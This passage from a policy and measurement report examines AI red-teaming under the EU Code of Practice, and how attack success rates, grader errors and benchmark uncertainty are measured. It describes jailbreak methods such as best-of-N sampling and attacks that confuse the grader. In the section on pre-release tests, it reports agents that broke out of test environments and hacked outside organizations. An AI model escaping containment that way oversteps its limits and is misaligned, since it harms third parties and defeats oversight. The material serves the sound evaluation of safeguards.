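The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on simple capability benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The earlier model can have gone on the market before the Code existed, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception can therefore apply even if neither model has ever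 faced an outside red team. Benchmark scores reveal little about safeguards, and a weakness nobody has looked for doesn't count as a known difference. This makes the exception safer for a model that lacks dangerous knowledge than for one that has it and relies on refusing requests for it.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Comparing these evaluators' findings with the results of tests before release could provide evidence on whether the earlier tests predicted what people found later.

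### From the test to the release

Signatories may release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weak testing and for safeguards that fail. As in NIST's draft, each company sets its own criteria. But under the Code it must also justify them, list the conditions that would invalidate the justification, and report all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability, which NIST only suggests.

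The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the company is acting in good faith, it can send a short interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. This procedure does not require the AI Office to approve the model first.

The Code also has a clearer rule on retesting than NIST's suggestion that developers "consider" another exercise. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. The grounds include new abilities, serious incidents and developments that undermine the external validity of its tests. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a new risk assessment before customers get the changed version, but it can reuse the parts of the old one that still apply. A new way around the safeguards that the red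 team never tried could also require an update, but the company would only have to make it within "a reasonable amount of time".

### What signing does and what the Commission can enforce

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies to every provider of a covered model. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company could in principle follow it and still break the law.

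The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Of these powers, access to models matters most for validation, because the AI Office could use it to have a second team repeat a company's tests.

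The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the subjects of the requests included external evaluation, security and the monitoring of how people use models.

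The Code's drafters doubted that the office had enough people for this work. In their 2025 statement, they recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. A regulator can do little with a long red-teaming report unless it has people who can judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

### Does the duty reach tests before release?

The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked outside organizations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. As of December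 6, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model still being tested seems to fit that description well.

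People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code offers some support for this view, since signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and that the exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. This would give the Commission another possible argument if a company's staff were already using the model in their daily work. It is less clear that a model in a closed test environment is "in service".

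Under the lawyers' reading, companies would still have a duty to red-team. Once a company releases a model, Article 55 applies, and the Commission can ask for the record of adversarial testing and punish the company if there is none. But the Commission might have no power over how safely the company ran those tests, or over a model that it tested and never released. This would leave a gap in oversight of the tests that need the most care, in which testers remove the safeguards and try to draw out the model's most dangerous abilities.

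### Two American state laws

California and New York also impose duties on developers of the largest models, but they regulate disclosure more than testing. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires a published safety framework. Neither law prescribes a red-teaming method, so a company can largely choose its own tests but must describe them publicly. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written an example framework that draws on both SB 53 and the European Code. It has sections on qualified teams, adequate resources and rigorous evaluations, which suggests that a company could use much the same document for both.

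### The standards that are still missing

Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols", but hardly any exist yet for red-teaming. The International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are writing a series of standards on testing AI systems, and Part 7, ISO/IEC 42119-7, covers red-teaming. According to a catalogue entry, a committee registered it as a new project (stage 20.00) on April 15, 2025. Its planned scope includes terminology, the choice of risks, objectives and attack routes, and methods for planning and running an exercise. The catalogue describes it as "technology-agnostic guidance", so it probably won't contain figures such as a minimum number of attempts against a chatbot.

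Part 8 covers the quality and safety of systems that answer written prompts with text, and its methods include red-teaming. ISO lists it as an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. It is supposed to build on Part 7, which is also unfinished. In November 2025, the two bodies published Part 2, a general overview of testing AI systems that explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. The public can see the titles, scopes and stages of Parts 7 and 8 but not the drafts, so outside review is harder than for NIST's drafts, which anyone can read and comment on.

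European harmonized standards would carry more legal weight. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice until such a standard is published. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have focused on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and do not appear to have published a harmonized standard for Article 55.

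A different European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, covers the security of AI systems. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* says the standard requires security testing before release, including tests for misuse and manipulation, and encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in reading the standard broadly. Meeting a European standard does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

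Consensus standards take a long time partly because so many people have to agree. A national standards body proposes a project, as Singapore did with Part 8, and the other members vote on whether to start. Experts nominated by the national bodies then write drafts, and the members comment and vote again. The committee tries to settle every serious objection, though it doesn't need unanimity. The meeting at which Singapore presented its proposal was due to bring together more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*.

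This process is a thorough form of expert review. If specialists from 35 countries have argued over the meaning of "successful attack", two companies are less likely to use the term differently. But the process may also favor vague wording, because members who disagree about whether a red team needs 20 days or 60 can still agree on "adequate time". Many of the experts work for companies that will have to follow the standard or hope to sell services based on it.

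But the members can approve a red-teaming standard without anyone having tried it out. Before a laboratory method becomes a standard, several laboratories often measure identical samples, and the published method reports how far apart their results were. A committee could similarly give five red teams the same protected model and the same draft standard, then publish the spread of their results with the final version.

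## Whether attack success rates can be compared

If five red teams attacked the same protected model, they might report success rates from 2 to 40 percent. Some teams may have been better than others, but all five could have done equally well and counted successes differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that people often conclude from such differences that one model is safer or one attack is stronger, when the figures support neither conclusion.

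### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with an imaginary test in which a new attack on a chatbot succeeds 65 percent of the time and an older one 40 percent. The new attack did better in this test, but anyone who calls it the better attack is also making a claim about goals and attempts outside the test. The 65 percent is then used to estimate the chance that the attack would succeed on a goal drawn from the whole range of goals that matter, which nobody can observe directly. They call this chance the attack success probability.

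They compare this to a drug trial in which 65 percent of patients survive on a new drug and 40 percent on the old one. If the first figure were for survival after two years and the second after three, the comparison would not show which drug was better, however many patients took part. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate ("conceptual coherence") and each rate estimates its own quantity accurately ("measurement validity"). Confidence intervals, which NIST's statistical guidance covers, account for chance variation but do not address either condition.

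Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the test questions have leaked into the newer model's training data, the test no longer measures the same thing. Different procedures can also give results that can be compared. Testing for toxic speech in Canada requires different prompts in English and French, but the results are comparable if both tests use the same definition.

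Chouldechova and colleagues direct this criticism at only some red-teaming. Many exercises aim only to show that a flaw exists, so that the developer can repair it. The ten flaws in the opening example are real whether the experts report a success rate of 50 percent or 1 percent. The criticism applies when somebody compares two rates. It also applies to a release rule such as "no more than 2 percent", because the limit is meaningful only if the tester calculates the rate as the rule's author intended.

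### A threat model with probabilities

The paper proposes defining the quantity with a "probabilistic threat model", which has three parts. The first is the success criterion, an exact rule for which responses count as undesirable, as an ideal judge would apply it. The second is a distribution of goals, which gives the harmful requests that matter and the weight of each. The third is the set of conditions, which covers the attacker's resources, information and constraints. For example, the attacker may be able to develop an attack on the target model itself, or may have to use a different model and hope that the attack transfers. The tester must also decide how to combine the results of several tries at the same goal.

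For the chatbot that might help criminals break into small businesses, the criterion for success could be that it produces a plan a novice could follow. The goals could reflect the kinds of business that criminals attack, and the conditions could be 80 hours of work through the public interface. A threat profile doesn't normally specify how often each request comes up or how to count successes.

Testers use a grader in place of an ideal judge and a list of prompts in place of every possible goal. An attack success rate can be wrong because these substitutes are poor or because the definition of failure is poor. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting every reply that contains the word "hibiscus" as a failure. A grader could apply this rule perfectly, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

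### Counting repeated tries

Most published attack success rates measure the share of goals that attacks achieved. Testers often count a goal as achieved if any one of many attempts works, so they can raise the rate just by making more attempts per goal.

Huang and colleagues, for example, reported that their attack succeeded on 89 percent of goals against a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31 percent for a rival attack. Their attack collected 392 replies for each goal, eight at each of 49 settings for how the model selects words, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The rival attack got one reply per goal. If each reply had a 1 percent chance of success, 392 replies would contain at least one success 98 percent of the time.

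If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 2 percent chance per try becomes 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40 percent, over 25 tries. Two teams could therefore correctly report 2 percent and 40 percent for the same attack on the same model, if one reports the success rate per try and the other reports the rate over 25 tries.

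This formula converts one kind of rate into the other only if all goals are equally hard. If attempts at one goal in twenty succeed 40 percent of the time and attempts at the rest never do, the average success rate per try is again 2 percent, but the attacker can achieve at most 5 percent of the goals, however many tries they make.

| How the average of 2 percent per try arises | Goals achieved in 25 tries | Goals achieved in 1,000 tries |
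|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2 percent chance | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| Most goals have a chance near zero and a few a much higher one (a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 4.9) | 17% | 42% |
| One goal in 20 has a 40 percent chance, the others none | 5% | 5% |

If the average chance of success is 2 percent per try, the share of goals achieved in 25 tries can range from 2 percent, when one goal in 50 is always achieved and the others never are, to 40 percent, when every goal has the same chance. In real sets of goals, the chances vary. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance of failing on any single goal falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over all goals falls much more slowly, because some goals have a tiny chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N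 Sampling* (2026) models the chances with a Beta distribution, as in the middle row, and finds that the goals with chances close to zero determine how fast the success rate grows over many tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of Huang's result came from the way successes were counted. They took 100 of the same goals and collected 49 replies at each setting. Against the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, about 20 percent of single replies succeeded at almost every setting. But the share of goals with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choices are. A higher temperature made success less likely for many goals but raised the chance slightly above zero for others, and over 49 replies even a small chance could produce at least one success.

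They also tested the smaller model without any attack, giving it 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 attacks by Chu and colleagues, the best reached 88 percent on this model, and most stayed below 60 percent. The two groups used different graders, so these figures are not strictly comparable either. Still, anyone who presents a sophisticated attack should show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request 50 times.

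The right rate depends on the threat. If the threat is a criminal who can try 25 times, the relevant rate is the chance of at least one success. A developer needs the rate per try to estimate how much harmful text thousands of casual users will receive. NIST has separately measured the effect of repeated attempts in its tests of whether attackers can hijack AI agents.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

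A grader can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes. When successes are rare, the second kind of error distorts the measured success rate more. Suppose 2 percent of attempts succeed, and the grader catches 90 percent of the successes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the failures. The measured rate will be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate. Of every 67 attempts flagged as successes, 49 are failures.

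If the tester knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of successes caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. In this example, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above.

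To learn the grader's error rates, people have to label a sample of responses that the grader has also judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labels to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That width might be good enough for a true rate near 50 percent but is useless for one near 2 percent. If the tester above knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 3.5 and 6.5 percent, the corrected rate could be anything from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. At such low rates, the grader's errors on failed attacks cause nearly all of the uncertainty that comes from the labels, so people should spend most of their time labeling failed attacks.

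The correction also assumes that the grader does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. It fails when the grader flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which the automated grader reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

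Comparisons are harder still, because the same grader may make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models with a true attack success rate of 50 percent and a grader that is right 80 percent of the time on both. On the first model, the grader catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of failures, so it reports a success rate of 60 percent. On the second, it catches 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures, so it reports 46 percent.

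When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two Claude models, a rule-based grader gave success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model grading the same attack gave 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the grader. Attacks can also bias a grader. Some use strings of nonsense to confuse the target model, which may then reply with something that sounds harmful but is useless.

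### How far graders and people disagree

The choice of grader alone can change the measured attack success rate by a factor of 25. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same 900 responses with the same instructions, and the resulting success rates ranged from 1.0 to 24.8 percent. The three smallest graders gave the lowest rates because they classified most harmful answers as "evasive". Many of the attacks disguised their requests as fiction or history, and the small graders seem to have reacted to the disguise. On a second set of 900 responses, one of these small graders found no successful attacks but still agreed with a stronger grader 78 percent of the time, because most of the responses were plain refusals that both recognized. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a grader can recognize a successful attack.

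Without the three small graders, the range on the first set was 12.2 to 24.8 percent, so a developer could still halve its published rate by choosing a convenient grader. Human annotators found a success rate of 27.1 percent, against the reference grader's 16.5 percent on the same sample, although that sample was small. The reference grader's overall rate stayed between 16.6 and 17.0 percent over three passes, even though its verdicts on individual responses differed in 12.1 percent of cases. Its overall rate is therefore reliable but may not be valid.

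Other studies also find that a grader agrees with itself much better than with other graders. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one grader gave conflicting verdicts on 4.7 percent of repeated pairs. Its agreement with a second grader on the main target was only 0.33 to 0.59 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two newer graders gave success rates that differed by about 30 percent for two models.

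*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which reports the most pessimistic results, compares four automated graders with human labels on 6,642 responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders did little better than guessing. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. That attack tries many variations until the grader flags a response as harmful, so its reported successes include the grader's mistakes. The graders were sometimes wrong even when they all agreed, so adding more graders may not help.

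But these labels cover only responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. This saved money but excluded the plain refusals that any grader recognizes, so accuracy over all responses would be higher than these figures. The labels also can't show how many successful attacks the first grader missed.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI got much better results with a more elaborate grader. It scored each response for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content, and counted an attack as successful only if the response passed all three tests. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the grader counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes but missed 23.6 percent of successes.

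Those misses matter because Timm and colleagues call an attack "universal" only if it succeeds on at least 75 percent of the goals in a field such as biology. At the average miss rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 76 percent, barely enough to qualify. In biology, where the grader missed 33 percent of successes, the same attack would score only 67 percent. Yet ten attacks on the model Grok 4.3 did qualify in biology. Either the grader missed fewer successes with those attacks or the 33 percent is a poor estimate, so a correction based on the average could be badly wrong for a particular attack.

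People also disagree with one another, and how much depends on the success rule. FAR.AI's labelers, who had detailed criteria with edge cases and first compared their verdicts on ten shared examples, reached a kappa of 0.80. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models give in when users challenge what they know, two people reached a kappa of only about 0.4, no better than their agreement with the automated grader. Most of the disagreements were over cases where the model partly gave in. When people can't agree on what counts as a success, there is no true rate to correct toward, and a clearer rule will help more than a better grader.

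### Test prompts that are not harmful

Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 prompts to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any attack, models complied with 31 to 52 percent of them, and with as many as 94 percent in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was a question about how adult website subscriptions work.

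They then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with only one of the prompts would have clearly violated the policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model was able to help with a campaign. In one case, Llama 3 asked for more information. The reported success rate of over 80 percent against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category is therefore poor evidence that these models were unsafe.

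Harmless prompts in a test set can hide improvements in a model's safeguards. If 30 of 100 goals are harmless questions that any model will answer, and attacks succeed on 2 percent of the other 70, the reported rate is 31.4 percent. If better safeguards then halve the success rate on those 70 to 1 percent, the reported rate falls only to 30.7 percent.

Goals can also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that unmodified goals from a widely used list of 100 often succeed against older models and sometimes against newer ones, possibly because some no longer breach the companies' policies. One remedy is to keep only the requests that models refuse when asked directly. This removes harmless requests, but it may also remove dangerous ones that a badly protected model answers without any attack, which are its worst failures.

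Another remedy is to compare a model's behavior under attack with its baseline, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does. In the example above, subtracting the 30 percent baseline would leave 1.4 percentage points before the improvement and 0.7 after it, so the improvement would be visible. But a model that answered every dangerous request without an attack would show no difference, so the baseline has to be reported with the difference.

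Asking experts is slower but more direct. Timm and colleagues had two specialists rate half of the 360 goals in their study. The specialists judged whether each request was feasible, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary uses, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its content. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge often has industrial or educational uses.

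Even a good list of goals does not make attack success rates comparable across kinds of harm. If attacks on a chatbot succeed for 40 percent of fraud goals and 10 percent of hacking goals, the fraud goals may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues see one clear exception, when both sets of goals come from what users actually ask. The rates then show which kind of harmful answer the model gives more readily in real use.

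### Can a developer still track its own product?

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to compare its attack success rate with other companies' rates. It wants to know only whether the rate is rising or falling across versions of its own chatbot, and it could argue that a rough measure is enough for that because it runs the same attacks, goals and grader on every version.

This works if the grader's error rates stay the same. With the grader from the earlier example, a fall in the true rate from 4 to 2 percent would appear as a fall from 8.4 to 6.7 percent. The false alarms cancel in the difference, and the true change shrinks by a fixed factor, here 0.85. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the same result for comparing two groups of molecules. The developer would correctly see that the rate had fallen, but might think it had fallen by a fifth when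 it had halved.

But a new version of a chatbot often refuses in a different style, and that can change the grader's error rates. Suppose the new version gives shorter, clearer refusals, so the grader wrongly counts only 2 percent of failed attacks as successes instead of 5 percent, while still catching 90 percent of successful ones. If the true success rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the reported rate becomes 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.96, or 5.5 percent, down from 6.7 percent. The developer would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become harder to misuse.

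*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if a tester measures a grader's errors on one model and uses them to correct the rate for another, the comparison can rank the models wrongly with high apparent confidence. In some of the paper's simulations, this correction was worse than none. The correction formula divides by the share of successes the grader catches minus its false-alarm rate, a difference that was 0.85 in the example. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology exam questions, this difference was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's.

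These were exam answers from two unrelated models, and successive versions of one chatbot may differ less. Even though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 come from different companies, FAR.AI's grader missed almost the same share of successful attacks on each (24.7 and 23.0 percent). Large gaps between models' results are also fairly reliable. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and found 63 universal ones against Grok 4.5 and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary grading errors probably can't explain that difference.

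The reply therefore holds for large changes but not for a fall from 6.7 to 5.5 percent. For small changes, people should check a fresh sample of the grader's verdicts on each version. The developer should also keep some goals out of its training data, so that the chatbot can't simply learn the list. Even then, the rate is suitable only for internal use. If the developer publishes it or compares it with a release limit, outsiders will read it as a measure of how safe the chatbot is, and a fixed procedure alone doesn't justify that reading.

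### What a standard must fix first

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, for instance with a probabilistic threat model, and choose quantities whose comparison would support their claim. They also recommend that testers check that complying with each test prompt would meet the success criterion, report the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, and correct the rates if the grader's errors differ significantly.

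Two other papers make this advice more specific. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that testers record whether success means a policy violation, any reply other than a refusal, useful help or a completed task, and whether the rate is a percentage of answers or of requests. Bin Safi asks for the grader's exact version, its full instructions, the number of responses it put in each category and how often its verdicts are inconsistent. A standard could combine these into a short set of conditions for comparing two rates.

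| Element | Minimum for a comparison |
|---|---|
| Success | The same written rule, with borderline cases decided in advance |
| Goals | The same list, or samples from the same defined range; evidence that each goal is harmful; the success rate without any attack |
| Counting | The same unit (tries or goals) and the same number of tries per goal |
| Attacker | The same access, information and time, and the same freedom to adapt the attack to the target |
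| Grader | The same version and instructions, or a correction for each grader; in both cases, human checks for each model and attack method |
| Record | The result of every try, listed by goal |

The last row would take little effort and solve the counting problem completely, since anyone with the full list of results could calculate either kind of rate. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyze. The harmful responses can stay private. Bin Safi published every verdict without the text of the responses, and a developer could let an external evaluator regrade the text confidentially.

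## NIST's statistical guidance for automated tests, and what it leaves out

Once a developer has the result of every try, listed by goal, it can calculate a success rate, but it still has to estimate how much chance affected that rate. If an automated attack achieves 6 of 100 goals on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, the model may not have changed. In early 2026 NIST published two documents that help, one on how to run an automated test and one on how to calculate the uncertainty in the results. Both are about benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions or tasks that a program scores. Their statistical methods are also useful for red-teaming, but only if the attacker doesn't learn from failed tries.

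### Three stages of a benchmark test

*Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) is a draft that NIST released on January 30, 2026, mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, use or independently evaluate AI systems. It divides an evaluation into three stages: defining the objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study AI agents, reviews the practices in each stage.

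The first stage matters most for validity. Evaluators state what they want to find out (Practice 1.1) and then look for a benchmark that measures it (Practice 1.2). A quiz on security terms is easy to score, but it doesn't measure whether a chatbot can help a novice break into a network. NIST cites claims about "mathematical reasoning" that rest on accuracy at answering math problems, and it treats how to close such gaps as an open question. Under Practice 1.1, NIST also says evaluators may look at best-case or worst-case behavior when the stakes are high, which is closer to what a red team wants to know than an average is.

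In the second stage, evaluators design the test to give comparable results, reflect real use and limit costs. They may also adjust the prompts and settings to get each model's best performance. These aims can conflict, because giving every model the same prompt for fairness may underestimate a model that needs different wording. NIST therefore wants evaluators to document their settings and check how much the results depend on them. One setting is the number of tries per question, which NIST treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

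The third stage begins with statistics in Practice 3.1, which distinguishes two sources of chance variation. The model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different list of questions might have given a different score. NIST adds that the statistical calculation may leave out other influences, such as prompt format. Under Practice 3.2, evaluators consider publishing the result for each question as well as the total, and NIST describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Practice 3.3 covers how to qualify the claims in a report.

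As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, still linked to the initial draft in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators. The final version will be SP 2400-802 if NIST numbers it the way it numbered its other recent AI drafts.

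### Accuracy on the list and accuracy beyond it

Evaluators often don't say which kind of accuracy they are reporting. The second document, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it.

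Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time the test is run. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 percent, with no uncertainty. But if the 100 questions represent thousands of similar ones, another 100 might have given 75 or 86 percent. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, and so a 95 percent confidence interval of about 72 to 88 percent. This interval is reasonable for generalized accuracy, the model's accuracy across all such questions, but far too wide for benchmark accuracy.

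Repeating each question does not reduce the standard error if the model always gives the same answers. If the model instead had an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, ten tries per question would reduce the standard error from 4 points to about 1.3. Most real benchmarks fall between these two cases. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider class of questions.

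### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend a "generalized linear mixed model" for estimating the wider figure. Researchers in other fields use such models routinely, but AI evaluators seldom do. The basic idea is that the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. In its standard form, the equation is:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*, where *d* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

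Here *p* is the chance that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly, *a* is the AI model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, unlike *p*, which must stay between 0 and 1. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed numbers and difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions.

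A model with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (*d* = 0), a 50 percent chance when *d* is 2 and a 12 percent chance when *d* is 4. The evaluator averages the chance over the whole distribution of difficulties to get the model's generalized accuracy. If σ is 2, the average is about 78 percent, which is lower than 88 percent because hard questions reduce the chance by more than easy ones can raise it.

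Keller and colleagues tested this method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and the simpler methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. A plain average had the widest margins of error, an average that used repeated tries had narrower ones, and the mixed model had the narrowest.

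The mixed model gets this extra precision by making more assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies. If these assumptions are wrong, its intervals may be too narrow. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and that the method worked well in the tests when the model was "well specified".

The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly difficult for the 22 AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. The labels may have been wrong even for humans. Either way, this is a reason for caution about proxy tasks, because experts may misjudge whether a proxy is easier than the real misuse.

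Another use is to separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The tested models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about simple tables and judgments of whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the arguments, their answers to the same question varied more, and their scores differed less between questions.

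### Goals in place of questions

In red-teaming, goals take the place of questions, and successful attacks take the place of correct answers. The network-security experts in the opening example got usable help on 10 of 20 tasks. That share is exactly 50 percent if those 20 are the only tasks that matter. If they are a random sample from a wider class, the 95 percent interval runs from 27 to 73 percent, and only more tasks would narrow it much. Testers rarely choose their goals at random, so even this interval may understate the uncertainty.

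Separating inconsistency from differences between goals also helps developers repair safeguards. If a safeguard fails on only a few goals, the developer can look for what those goals have in common, but there is no obvious place to start when failures are spread evenly across goals.

The mixed model is least useful when no attempt succeeds, which is the result developers most want to see. The best-fitting value for the attacker's ability is then minus infinity, and the data contain no information about how much the goals differ. A simpler calculation still gives an upper limit on the chance of success. If each of *n* independent attempts has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. For 300 attempts the limit is 0.99 percent, and 3 ÷ *n* is a good approximation.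 Kaur's figure of 299 prompts comes from solving the same equation for *n* instead.

The upper limit of 1 percent depends on the 300 attempts being independent. Suppose they are ten near-identical tries at each of 30 goals. If the first try at a goal fails, the other nine will probably fail too, so they add little information. The effective number of attempts is then nearer 30, and the upper limit is about 10 percent.

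Survey statisticians use a standard correction for this problem. For *n* attempts, with *m* per goal, the effective number of attempts is *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the results of attempts at the same goal. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

| Correlation between tries at the same goal | Effective number of attempts | Approximate upper limit on the success rate |
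|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

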